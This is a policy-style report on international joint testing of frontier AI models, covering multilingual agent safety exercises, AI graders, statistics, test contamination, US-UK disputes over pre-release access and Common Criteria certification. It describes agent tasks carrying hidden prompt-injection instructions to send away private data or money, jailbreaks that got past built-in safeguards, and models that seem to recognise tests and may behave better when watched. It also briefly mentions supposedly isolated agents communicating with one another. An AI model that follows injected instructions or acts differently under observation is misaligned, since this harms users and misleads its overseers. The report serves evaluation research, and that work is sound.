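Translating the tests also affected how answers were judged. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt meant to test respect for copyright used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping the user was no longer a violation. Two institutes could therefore correctly reach opposite verdicts on the same answer to the same prompt.

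### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

The third exercise tested agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as obtaining a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send away private data or money. A third group contained an accidental hazard, such as a password in one of the tweets that the user asked the agent to post from a file. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not harm anyone.

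In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that the two agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks. The larger model's best rate in any language was about 57%, and the smaller model's was about 35%. For a few combinations of model and type of risk, the rate reached 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% for the best combinations in the earlier conversational exercise. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

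The 40% figure also leaves out tasks that the agents failed without doing anything harmful. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request, and often if it couldn't get its tools to work. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. The smaller model leaked less in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team suspected that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. They expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

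In the cyber part, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on two public sets of hacking puzzles. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the office ran some of these tests itself, so the Commission's own testers have practised joint testing with other governments.

### How well AI graders agreed with people

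Two agents doing 156 tasks in nine languages produced about 2,800 records, each with the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and its final answer. People read these records, but a tester who has an unreleased model for a week could hardly arrange that. The obvious alternative is to have another AI model grade the records.

In the conversational exercise, the AI grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). The most common disagreement was over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the grader accepted because of the warning.

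Grading agents was harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one grader disagreed with people about 23% of the time on average, and the other about 28%. Disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% by language and was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If an agent started a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, for example, people failed it for going along with the request, while some graders passed it because it hadn't finished the task. The graders were usually too lenient, though in Mandarin they were stricter than people.

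Part of the increase may come from a better procedure. After the second exercise, participants suggested hiding the AI's verdicts from the human judges to avoid influencing them, and Singapore did this in the third. Human judgment is also an imperfect standard, since some judges in the second exercise changed their minds when they reread the same prompt. But an AI grader that disagrees with people in a quarter of cases, mostly in the same direction, can easily create a gap of several points between the results of two institutes that use different graders. For now, the AI could sort the records and pick out doubtful ones, while people judge those and a random sample of the rest.

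### Who did the work

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the reports to record what each member had done. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada translated prompts, judged answers and analysed results, but have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. For the third exercise, Kenya also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, which Singapore ran and scored under its own rules.

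Canada's role suggests that money is not the whole explanation, and both countries may have preferred this division of work. The arrangement was also efficient, because Singapore could run the tests in every language with the same settings. But a member that only receives outputs can't easily repeat a test when it doubts the result. This matters most for Kiswahili, where Kenya had the expertise to spot the graders' mistakes but did not control the grading.

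Adan and colleagues want each participant to get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. For open-weight models, the main burden would be computing and staff time. For an unreleased model, every extra institute would also add a security risk. As a compromise, one institute could run the main test and a second could repeat a sample of it, with members taking turns as the second institute.

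Participation has also been uneven. The United States helped lead the first exercise, had a small part in the second and did not join the third. Adan and colleagues found no later exercise published by October 2026, so no published test by all ten members covers models released since the third.

### What "the same test" requires

Suppose two institutes each report how many of the forty programs from the earlier example a model can break into. Even if they use the same programs, several other things have to match before their counts are comparable. The examples in the table come from the three exercises and from the Network's later guidance.

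| What has to match | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model version and hosting | One host may run a compressed copy that performs worse |
| Task version | One hacking puzzle named a file incorrectly, which caused four of ten attempts to fail |
| Prompts | Different instructions moved the reading score from 73.3 to 82.7 |
| Tools | Without its Python tool, one model used far more tokens on the same puzzles |
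| Attempts | A model may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next |
| Token limit | Too low a limit stops the model before it finishes |
| Scoring | Two graders may disagree about a half-finished harmful task |
| Logs | Without full records, nobody can find out why two scores differ |

The number of attempts can greatly affect the result. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into a certain program each time it tries. An institute that reports the average success rate will record about 30%. Another that gives the model ten tries and counts any success has a 97% chance of recording the program as broken, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.97. This kind of variation occurred in the third exercise, where one model solved 45 of 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others. Counting any success is often more informative for cyberattacks, where one success may be enough, but both institutes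 have to use this method for their results to be comparable.

The detailed results in the report on the third exercise show that higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E and hardly affected Model F. The two models are reversed in the report's list of key findings and in the UK AI Security Institute's summary, probably because someone swapped two labels. A reader with only the summary would adjust the wrong model. This is a good argument for sharing logs, since a reader who had them could quickly check which version is right.

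*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, separates how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. The network's members want scoring to be the same whenever evaluators compare results, while prompts and settings depend on the test's purpose, as in OpenAI's advice to evaluators.

The cyber part of the third exercise suggests a way to compare results fairly and also find each model's best performance. The three institutes first ran a baseline with the same temperature, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time. When testing a frontier model, each institute could run the common baseline and then use its remaining time to try to improve the model's performance. The baseline would show whether the institutes' setups gave similar results,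 and they would judge the model's danger by the highest credible result.

### When a gap is only chance

Even two identical setups will rarely produce identical scores. If two institutes test the same model, each on 200 tasks that it draws separately from a large pool, one might find a pass rate of 40% and the other 47%.

The standard error shows how much a result would typically vary from one random draw to another. For a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or about 3.5 points for each institute. For the difference between two separate samples, the squares of the two errors add up:

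√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.47 × 0.53 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

The gap of 7 points is about 1.4 standard errors. If the two tests were equivalent, a gap at least this large would appear about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to +17 points. The gap may be due to chance, but the institutes can't conclude that their tests agree, because a real difference of 10 or 15 points would also fit the data. Each institute would need about 780 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 40% and 47%.

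The two institutes could learn more without adding tasks if both used the same 200. Suppose the model passes 80 tasks at the first institute and 94 at the second, and its results match on 170. Of the other 30, it passes 22 only at the second institute and 8 only at the first. If chance alone decided those 30, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The institutes could be fairly confident that something in their setups differed, and they could look for it in the 30 pairs of logs.

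The three exercises were often too small to measure fine differences reliably. In the agent exercise, a gap of two percentage points for one model in one language amounted to about three tasks. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes a similar point with the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better.

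More tasks would reduce the standard error, but that covers only random variation. In the first exercise, the American and British institutes reported standard errors of about half a point on the maths test, but their original scores differed by more than five points. Running ten times as many problems would not have corrected the error caused by faulty software.

### What the members agree on

In late 2025, the members met in San Diego to discuss such problems with researchers and companies, and the UK published a summary in February 2026. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to learn before they start, and choose on that basis whether to test a model's best or typical performance. Evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for faults, state the uncertainty and report each evaluation separately. The main findings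 should make sense to non-specialists. Evaluations should also take account of different languages and cultures.

These points are sensible and hard to object to. The questions that the members left open are more difficult:

- Should every evaluation start from a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators do first when they lack money, time and people?
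- How much should they publish?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, with its tools and filters, instead of the model alone?

Several members have since suggested answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of their papers. Singapore's paper covers testing whole systems, and Canada's covers what to publish. The French institute recommends that evaluators with few resources first ask which decision the test should inform and which results would change it. They can then run a light test and test further only if it finds something. This would suit auditors who receive many checkpoints and can't examine all of them fully.

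### The guidance of July 2026

The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. It recommends that third-party evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring begin with small trial runs, keep full logs, compare AI graders' scores with human graders' scores on a representative sample, and check whether their results roughly match published scores. A large discrepancy may mean that the evaluator's copy of the model is damaged or badly configured.

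One of the most useful rules guards against overfitting. An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts until a model does well on certain tasks will overestimate how well it does on new ones. The Network therefore recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score.

This works well for a test with thousands of questions, but less well for the expensive, realistic tasks that matter most for frontier models. With forty programs, only eight to twelve would remain for the final score. If the model broke into four of ten, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 17% to 69%. The document says that the percentages are rules of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more. An evaluator with only forty programs might do better to tune the setup on other,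 similar programs and keep all forty for the final score.

The document's scope is a bigger limitation. It gives no detailed advice on agents and does not cover attacks on safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, expert assessments, or studies of how much a model helps people. These make up most of the evidence that developers and outside testers used for models such as GPT-6 Astra. The document also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so readers can't use it to judge whether twelve successful break-ins are alarming. The members plan to focus particularly on agents in their next guidance.

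The document's recommendations are mostly that evaluators record and justify their choices, which are left to them. Two institutes could follow every recommendation and still publish results that are not comparable, because they used different tasks and token limits. An accreditor could use the document as a checklist for basic competence, but a standardised evaluation would need further agreement on tasks, settings and scoring.

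### Public tests and secret tests

When institutes agree on fixed tasks, it does more damage if those tasks leak into the training data of later models, and published tasks tend to leak. The Network used mostly public tests in its exercises and put the translated prompts from the second exercise online. This was reasonable for developing methods, since anyone could check and reuse the material, but it makes those prompts less reliable for testing new models.

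Test designers sometimes insert a distinctive string of text into published material so that developers can recognise the material and leave it out of their training data, or others can detect it later. This helps only if developers filter their data properly. The Canadian government's paper recommends holding back part of every test. If a model does much better on the public part than on the hidden part, contamination is a likely reason. The hidden part may have to be large, because a developer can use the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training.

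Keeping test tasks secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. The hacking puzzle with the wrong file name came from a public benchmark, so anyone could have discovered the mistake. In a secret test, the same mistake might lower every model's score for years. A developer that fails a secret test can fairly complain if it can't examine the tasks, and one that passes benefits from any fault that made the test too easy.

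The Canadian paper proposes different levels of disclosure for different readers. The public would learn the purpose, method, settings and uncertainty of a test, and how the evaluators built and checked the hidden tasks. Trusted bodies, such as the Network's members, could receive sensitive details. Developers would learn which weaknesses they need to fix. For tests related to biological weapons and cyberattacks, this is clearly better than publishing everything.

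Joint testing would work best if a second institute had to inspect and rerun each secret test before anyone relied on the results. Two or three of the ten institutes would be enough to catch most mistakes, so the others would not need copies. The institutes could also publish harmless tasks after replacing them, which would let outsiders check old results, though only after a delay. The developer may still see the questions when testers send them to a model on its servers, so contracts would need to stop the company from storing those questions or using them for training.

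### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently in a test even if it has never seen the tasks. In the English part of the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues noticed at least two cases in which the larger model seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, and five for the smaller one. One agent was asked to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number. It did so, but described the task as an exercise and added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

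This makes the result hard to interpret. The agent might have refused if it had believed the application was real, in which case the test made it look more dangerous than it was. A more capable model might behave well because it suspects it is being watched, and so look safer than it is. The second error is worse for a release decision, and it was Apollo's concern with GPT-6 Astra.

The Network advises evaluators to report any such remarks and discuss how they affect the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is still an open research problem. A fixed international test could make recognition easier, because every institute would use the same format, fictional companies and tools year after year.

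More realistic tasks would help. Some simulated tools in the agent exercise did not accept commands that work on the real service, which confused the agents and revealed that the service was simulated. But the accident at UK AISI shows the danger of making a test realistic by connecting it to the real internet. A safer approach is to build better simulations and change their surface details for each round, while keeping difficulty and scoring the same. Evaluators would then have to check that the new versions were equally difficult.

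### How quickly a standard ages

The school maths test in the first exercise was already too easy to separate the best models in 2024. The members knew this when they chose it, but it did no harm because they wanted to compare methods. If they had written the test into an international standard, institutes might have spent the following years giving it to new models that could all pass it.

Test settings can go out of date as quickly as tasks. In July 2025, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes on the hacking puzzles. The members warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and UK AISI's cyber tests with 100 million tokens showed that it didn't. A standard limit of 2.5 million would have made results easy to compare, but much too reassuring for those models.

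A standard could instead contain a rule for choosing the limit. For example, institutes could keep doubling it until that added less than one percentage point to the score, and then all use that limit for that model. This would cost more for better models, and an institute with a small budget might have to stop early and report that the score was still rising.

Replacing tasks is harder because scores on a new set cannot be compared directly with older models' scores. To connect the two sets of scores, the institutes could run both the old and new tasks on the same few models for one round. If a model passed 60% of the old tasks and 35% of the new ones, a later score of 40% on the new set would not look like a decline. The overlap would roughly double the work in that round, and the members would need to agree in advance who pays for it and how often to do it.

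## The US asks to test before the UK

Shared tests are of little use to an institute that can't access the model. Access to unreleased American models used to depend mainly on the companies that built them. During 2026 it came to depend on the US government too, and in September the White House asked two companies to let American officials test new models before British officials did.

### Joint tests in late 2024

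In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested unreleased versions of two models, OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. They tested the models' abilities in cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. Each institute mostly ran its own tests, and the two then published joint reports. In the American institute's cyber tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. Publicly known jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of the American institute's attempts.

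The cooperation went deeper in 2025. That September, Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). The researchers tried to get around early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI each worked voluntarily with both institutes on safeguards. So government testers were already getting unfinished versions of some models, although no law required it.

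### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding security flaws, and the Trump administration began to move faster on AI security. Some officials wanted the government to receive new models first, but without the power to block their release, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). One plan would have let companies share models up to 90 days before launch, Srivastava reported for Reuters in *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*.

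Under the order that President Trump signed on 2 June, developers may give the US government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them more widely. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues describe the process in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. Government agencies create classified tests of cyber ability and choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, consults other officials and decides which models cross the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models". After the government's early access, a covered model goes to "trusted partners", chosen in collaboration with the government, and then to the public.

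This is staged access with a government in place of the accredited auditor. But the order covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not count as a covered model unless it was also good at hacking.

The definition is also secret, so developers can't look up the threshold. Levi and colleagues therefore advise companies to assess their own models' cyber abilities and get security clearances for staff who will deal with the government. Secrecy protects the test tasks, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing a bad test.

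The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related criticism that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models as third parties, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. But they do depend on government contracts, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

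Officials completed the framework by its August deadline, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The text was not public when the White House invited developers to discuss it on 4 August. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were unhappy with what they saw as an inconsistent approach to safety reviews.

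### How voluntary the first look is

The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a framework that relies on incentives rather than requiring government approval before release. But the incentives may be strong. Levi and colleagues warn that a company that stays out could find it harder to win government contracts.

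Participation soon began to look less optional. On 12 June, the government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the authorities who they were, according to teiss' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. In July, CNBC reported that the companies' partner lists would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that participation is voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, because a company may be legally free to refuse but still have an obvious reason to agree if it has just had a model suspended.

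Britain learned in June that it had little influence over such decisions. Its government asked for an exemption from the export ban, but The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. UK AISI still tested Claude Mythos 5 in July, when the model was otherwise restricted to selected American organisations, so the US government was then still distinguishing between allies testing a model and using it.

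### CAISI's record and resources

CAISI was already testing models for the US government when Trump signed the order. In May 2026 it announced new agreements for pre-release testing. CGTN (2026) reported that these built on Biden-era agreements, which officials had renegotiated. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to reviews before release.

Outsiders can see only part of what CAISI has done since. Its public work includes a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a news list from its parent agency, NIST, mentions joint work with UK AISI. Tests of unreleased models are mostly not public, so outsiders couldn't judge how thorough they were even if they knew the total number of evaluations. The June order made this worse. Some officials thought it gave CAISI's job to a new group, and CAISI's ability to publish its findings came into doubt, according to a Wall Street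 Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it remains the industry's main point of contact for testing, according to NIST. Its funding is a more serious problem. The commentary *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* argues that even $84 million, more than five times CAISI's present budget, would be too little. UK AISI, by contrast, is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to Bloomberg. The NSA is far larger than either, but outsiders cannot tell how many of its staff work on testing AI. If the US tests first and alone, companies may therefore lack findings from UK AISI, the better-funded civilian institute, when they could most easily act on them.

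### What happened in September

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026). Anthropic said that only certain US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The Financial Times reported concern among British officials. In public, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

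Neither UK AISI's accident in July nor the restriction to American organisations fully explains the decision. The institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests after the accident, but it still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about the time of the decision. It had also tested Mythos 5 when that model was under a similar restriction.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. The official said the US went first "because they're American companies" and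 that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

Two days before that report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to these launches and describes Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic did not submit to the institute. It is less clear whether OpenAI withheld its two models from the institute.

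The British government lobbied against the request, mostly in private. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that UK AISI would keep its early access. According to Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026), he was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

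Much of this story rests on unnamed officials, so some parts are better established than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | Politico reported it, and an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request | Politico's report |
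| The US wanted to secure its own systems first | One unnamed senior US official |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | Press reports; Anthropic declined to comment to Politico |
| OpenAI withheld models too | Unconfirmed; OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg |
| The US reversed its position | The Telegraph's report, followed by Narayan's public statement that access would continue |

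Politico and Reuters describe a request, while Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing models. The difference matters because a company can decline a request, at least in theory.

As of December 2026, the UK has its access back, but the terms are not public. The US may still test first and then let the UK begin, or both may begin together. It is also unclear whether UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2 before their release in November. The lack of a public statement is little evidence either way, since the British government told Parliament in January that it does not give "a running commentary" on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). UK AISI and Anthropic are still working together. On 23 October they published companion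 reports on the July accident, including Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Why a home state wants to go first

If a model can find unknown flaws in software that runs power stations, the US government has good reason to test it first and look for those flaws before anyone else can. Each additional tester also learns about the flaws and might leak them.

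But this is a better argument for delaying a release than for making an ally's testers wait. UK AISI could test a model while American agencies fixed their systems, without either slowing the other down. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software, so they need the warning just as early. The argument justifies making British testers wait only if the US thinks they might leak the model or what they find with it. The July accident might give some grounds for that worry, but the official quoted by Politico gave a different reason.

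Testing first can also give the home state an advantage it doesn't want to share. The NSA gathers intelligence by getting into foreign systems, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a software flaw secret and use it. Other governments can't tell whether a 30-day delay is for repairing software or exploiting it.

Once access is a matter of national security, the home state also has to rank its allies. A country that officials secretly rank low has no way to appeal. Britain, Canada and Australia belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the US, so they might hear about a dangerous ability through secret channels. The Network's other members, including Kenya and Singapore, are not in the alliance. Germany, which takes part in the Network only through the EU, has asked for access to Mythos, according to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes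 a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access out of open politics.

A developer's home state isn't always obvious. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner. Butcher's summary of the Telegraph report lists Google DeepMind's models among those UK AISI can test again, although Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. If the restriction did cover Google DeepMind, British officials needed American permission to test a London-based company's models.

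### Three ways to order access

Governments could share early access in at least three ways.

| Arrangement | What the home state has to accept | What other countries still risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous access | Another government may find a dangerous ability first | The home state can still cut off access |
| Home state first, with a fixed deadline | It can't extend its head start whenever it likes | Less time to test, and a period when only one government knows of a danger |
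| One shared team | Foreign staff see its methods and results | The host can send them home, and one mistake affects everyone's result |

Suppose a developer has a model ready for testing and plans to launch it 30 days later. That leaves about 21 working days, slightly more than the minimum of 20 that Charnock and colleagues recommend. With simultaneous access, both governments get all 21. If the home state has sole access for the first 10 days, the second government gets about 14 working days. If the home state uses all 30 days that the June order allows, the second government gets none before launch, unless the developer delays the launch by four weeks.

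The order of access matters most when the launch date is fixed. A deadline for the home state helps only if the second tester is also guaranteed a minimum testing period before release. One solution would be to delay the launch by a day for every extra day the home state takes. The developer would then press the home state to finish on time, whereas now it has more reason to drop the second tester.

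Simultaneous access seems the best of the three for most tests. It gives both governments enough time, and a second institute can notice what the first missed. This would also partly answer the criticism that the NSA sets its own standard and judges models against it. Two or three institutes could test each model and send their conclusions to the rest. The home state could still run its classified tests separately, as long as it didn't make the others wait for the results.

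A shared team would go further than the tests of 2024, in which each institute kept its own staff and tools. It could work on the developer's servers with a single set of accounts, which would reduce the opportunities for theft. But the home state would have to let foreign staff see sensitive results as they appeared, and probably wouldn't let them take part in its classified tests. A team that worked only on unclassified tests would be much easier to agree on. It would also need a second group to check its work.

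The US would probably find a fixed deadline easiest to accept, since the US would still test first. For Britain, even a 10-day wait with a guaranteed start would be better than the wait in September, which had no public end date. The drawback is that the home state decides what happens when the deadline passes. If it finds something alarming in a model on day nine, it may well break the agreement, and other countries most need to know about models like that.

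None of the three arrangements removes the underlying dependence. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) describes a white paper warning that the US has shown it can withdraw its AI models from service by government order. The white paper also cautions that sovereign control of AI is a complex problem. The British and Australian institutes have agreed to work together, as announced in *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*. Allies can still share what they know in this way, but better methods don't help much if neither institute has the model.

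A written agreement between governments would help more than Narayan's assurance. It could require notice before the home state withdraws access, a named official who makes the decision, and a reason shared with the other government in confidence. The home state could still refuse access, but it couldn't do so by informally asking companies and leaving its allies to find out from the press.

### Models from China

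China, the home state of developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai, is outside the Network, so none of these arrangements would cover them without a separate agreement. WilmerHale contrasts the voluntary American framework with the regimes in China and the EU. Chinese companies must register public chatbots with the authorities before launch, but that review focuses heavily on political content, so it may reveal little about cyberattacks or biological weapons. Foreign institutes don't take part in it.

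Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. When Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, CAISI, UK AISI and a small institute in Nairobi could all test the model at the same time, with white-box access and without asking permission. No government can take that access back. But attackers get the weights at the same moment, and anything testers find comes too late to stop the release. The risk for other countries is therefore that they get access to Chinese models only when everyone else does, whereas with American models they risk losing access.

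If a Chinese company kept a dangerous model closed, foreign institutes could query it only after release, as ordinary customers. Simultaneous access would require Beijing to show unreleased models to American and British officials, who would have to offer something similar in return. Neither side seems likely to agree to that while the US hesitates to share models with Britain. An agreement to warn each other about specific dangers, such as a model that attacks outside systems during a test, would be more realistic because neither government would have to share a model.

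## How other industries accept each other's tests

A government that can't test a model in time could rely on another country's results. Under a mutual recognition agreement, one country accepts another's test results or certificates. This saves companies from repeating the same tests in every market, but each country has to trust testers it did not choose. Makers of secure IT products and medical devices have worked under such agreements for years. In both industries, private firms do the testing or auditing, and public authorities supervise them.

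### From a vendor's claim to a certificate

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. A company that wants to sell a firewall to several governments first writes a Security Target, which lists the security functions the company claims for the firewall and the parts of it that the test will cover. The company often has to base this document on a Protection Profile, a standard set of requirements for that kind of product.

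The company then hires a licensed laboratory. GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review by the US Congress's watchdog, found that American vendors could pick any of ten accredited laboratories and negotiate the price. The laboratory sets up the firewall by following the company's manual, runs the tests and looks for publicly known weaknesses. A national certifying body reviews this work and issues the certificate. It publishes the Security Target and a certification report, but not the laboratory's full technical report.

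*SoK* (Patel, 2026) describes the work from a former evaluator's point of view. For example, a company might claim that its product supports twelve encryption options, but the evaluator connects to it and finds only nine. The evaluator can check this easily because the requirement is a list.

The Common Criteria standard has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means more extensive checking, not necessarily a more secure product, according to the Indian government's Common Criteria site. The United States has stopped using the levels in its own scheme and tests every product in a category against the same profile.

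Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) accept one another's certificates. CCRA's *Common Criteria* lists 36 members, of which 18 issue certificates and 18 only accept them. Before a country can issue certificates, experts from other members shadow its certifying body.

The UK stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still accepts those from other countries. According to CCRA's *News and Events*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had concluded that tests of individual products were becoming less relevant to overall security, and that British demand for certificates was limited.

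### Why recognition stops at a low level

Members used to recognise certificates up to EAL4, according to atsec (2012), a company that tests IT security. In September 2012, the CCRA management committee agreed to lower the limit to EAL2, except for products tested against a "collaborative" profile that governments, vendors and laboratories write together. A revised arrangement put the lower limit into effect in 2014. Laboratories still do more thorough evaluations, but other members don't have to recognise the extra assurance.

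The committee said that collaborative profiles would help make results repeatable and comparable. Gerald Krummeck, who ran atsec's German laboratory, wrote more bluntly in *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (atsec, 2012) that some countries had apparently decided they could not trust others' certificates at the old levels. A reader replied that the change was a response to slow, expensive evaluations of products that vendors had often stopped selling by the time the evaluations finished. Both explanations are plausible, because a more thorough evaluation takes longer and depends more on the evaluator's judgement, which a foreign government can't check as easily as a list of prescribed tests.

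Two countries objected to the lower limit. Krummeck himself objected that a laboratory that only works through a checklist isn't really looking at security. He compared evaluators to doctors, who may start with a questionnaire but should not diagnose only the diseases on it, and to judges, who may disagree but must give reasons that a higher court can examine. His company sold evaluations, so it had an interest in the outcome, but his argument is good and applies strongly to frontier AI. A checklist from early 2026 would probably not have included a test of whether 1,200 supposedly isolated agents could communicate with one another, as OpenAI's agents did that July.

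European countries have gone further than the CCRA. The EU's Common Criteria scheme has issued certificates since February 2025, according to *EUCC*, a page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The scheme replaced the national schemes, which could no longer issue new certificates from March 2026. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* reports that the company's certification body can issue certificates up to the equivalent of EAL5. This deeper recognition depends on EU law and common rules for authorising laboratories, which the CCRA's wider membership does not have.

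### Cost, delay and paperwork

In *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2022) asked makers of IT products what discouraged them from using the Common Criteria. Of about 60 who answered, 61% agreed that evaluation took too long compared with a product's life, 54% that it cost too much for its benefits, and 43% that the documentation requirements were prohibitive. Still, 61% rejected the statement that a certificate added nothing to their products. The paper cites estimates that a typical certification takes six months to a year and that the average cost is $250,000. The researchers recruited partly through Common Criteria conferences and user groups, so the respondents probably knew the scheme better than most companies do.

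Complaints about delay date back to at least 2006, when a Cisco manager said that waits of 10 to 18 months were common and that a product could be obsolete before it was approved, according to FCW's *GAO* (2006).

A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. When the vendor fixes a security flaw, customers have to choose between the new version, which the laboratory has not tested, and the certified version, which has a known flaw. Certifying bodies can extend a certificate to cover small updates, but Patel notes that they work more slowly than attackers. The old certificate normally stays on the CCRA's list for five years.

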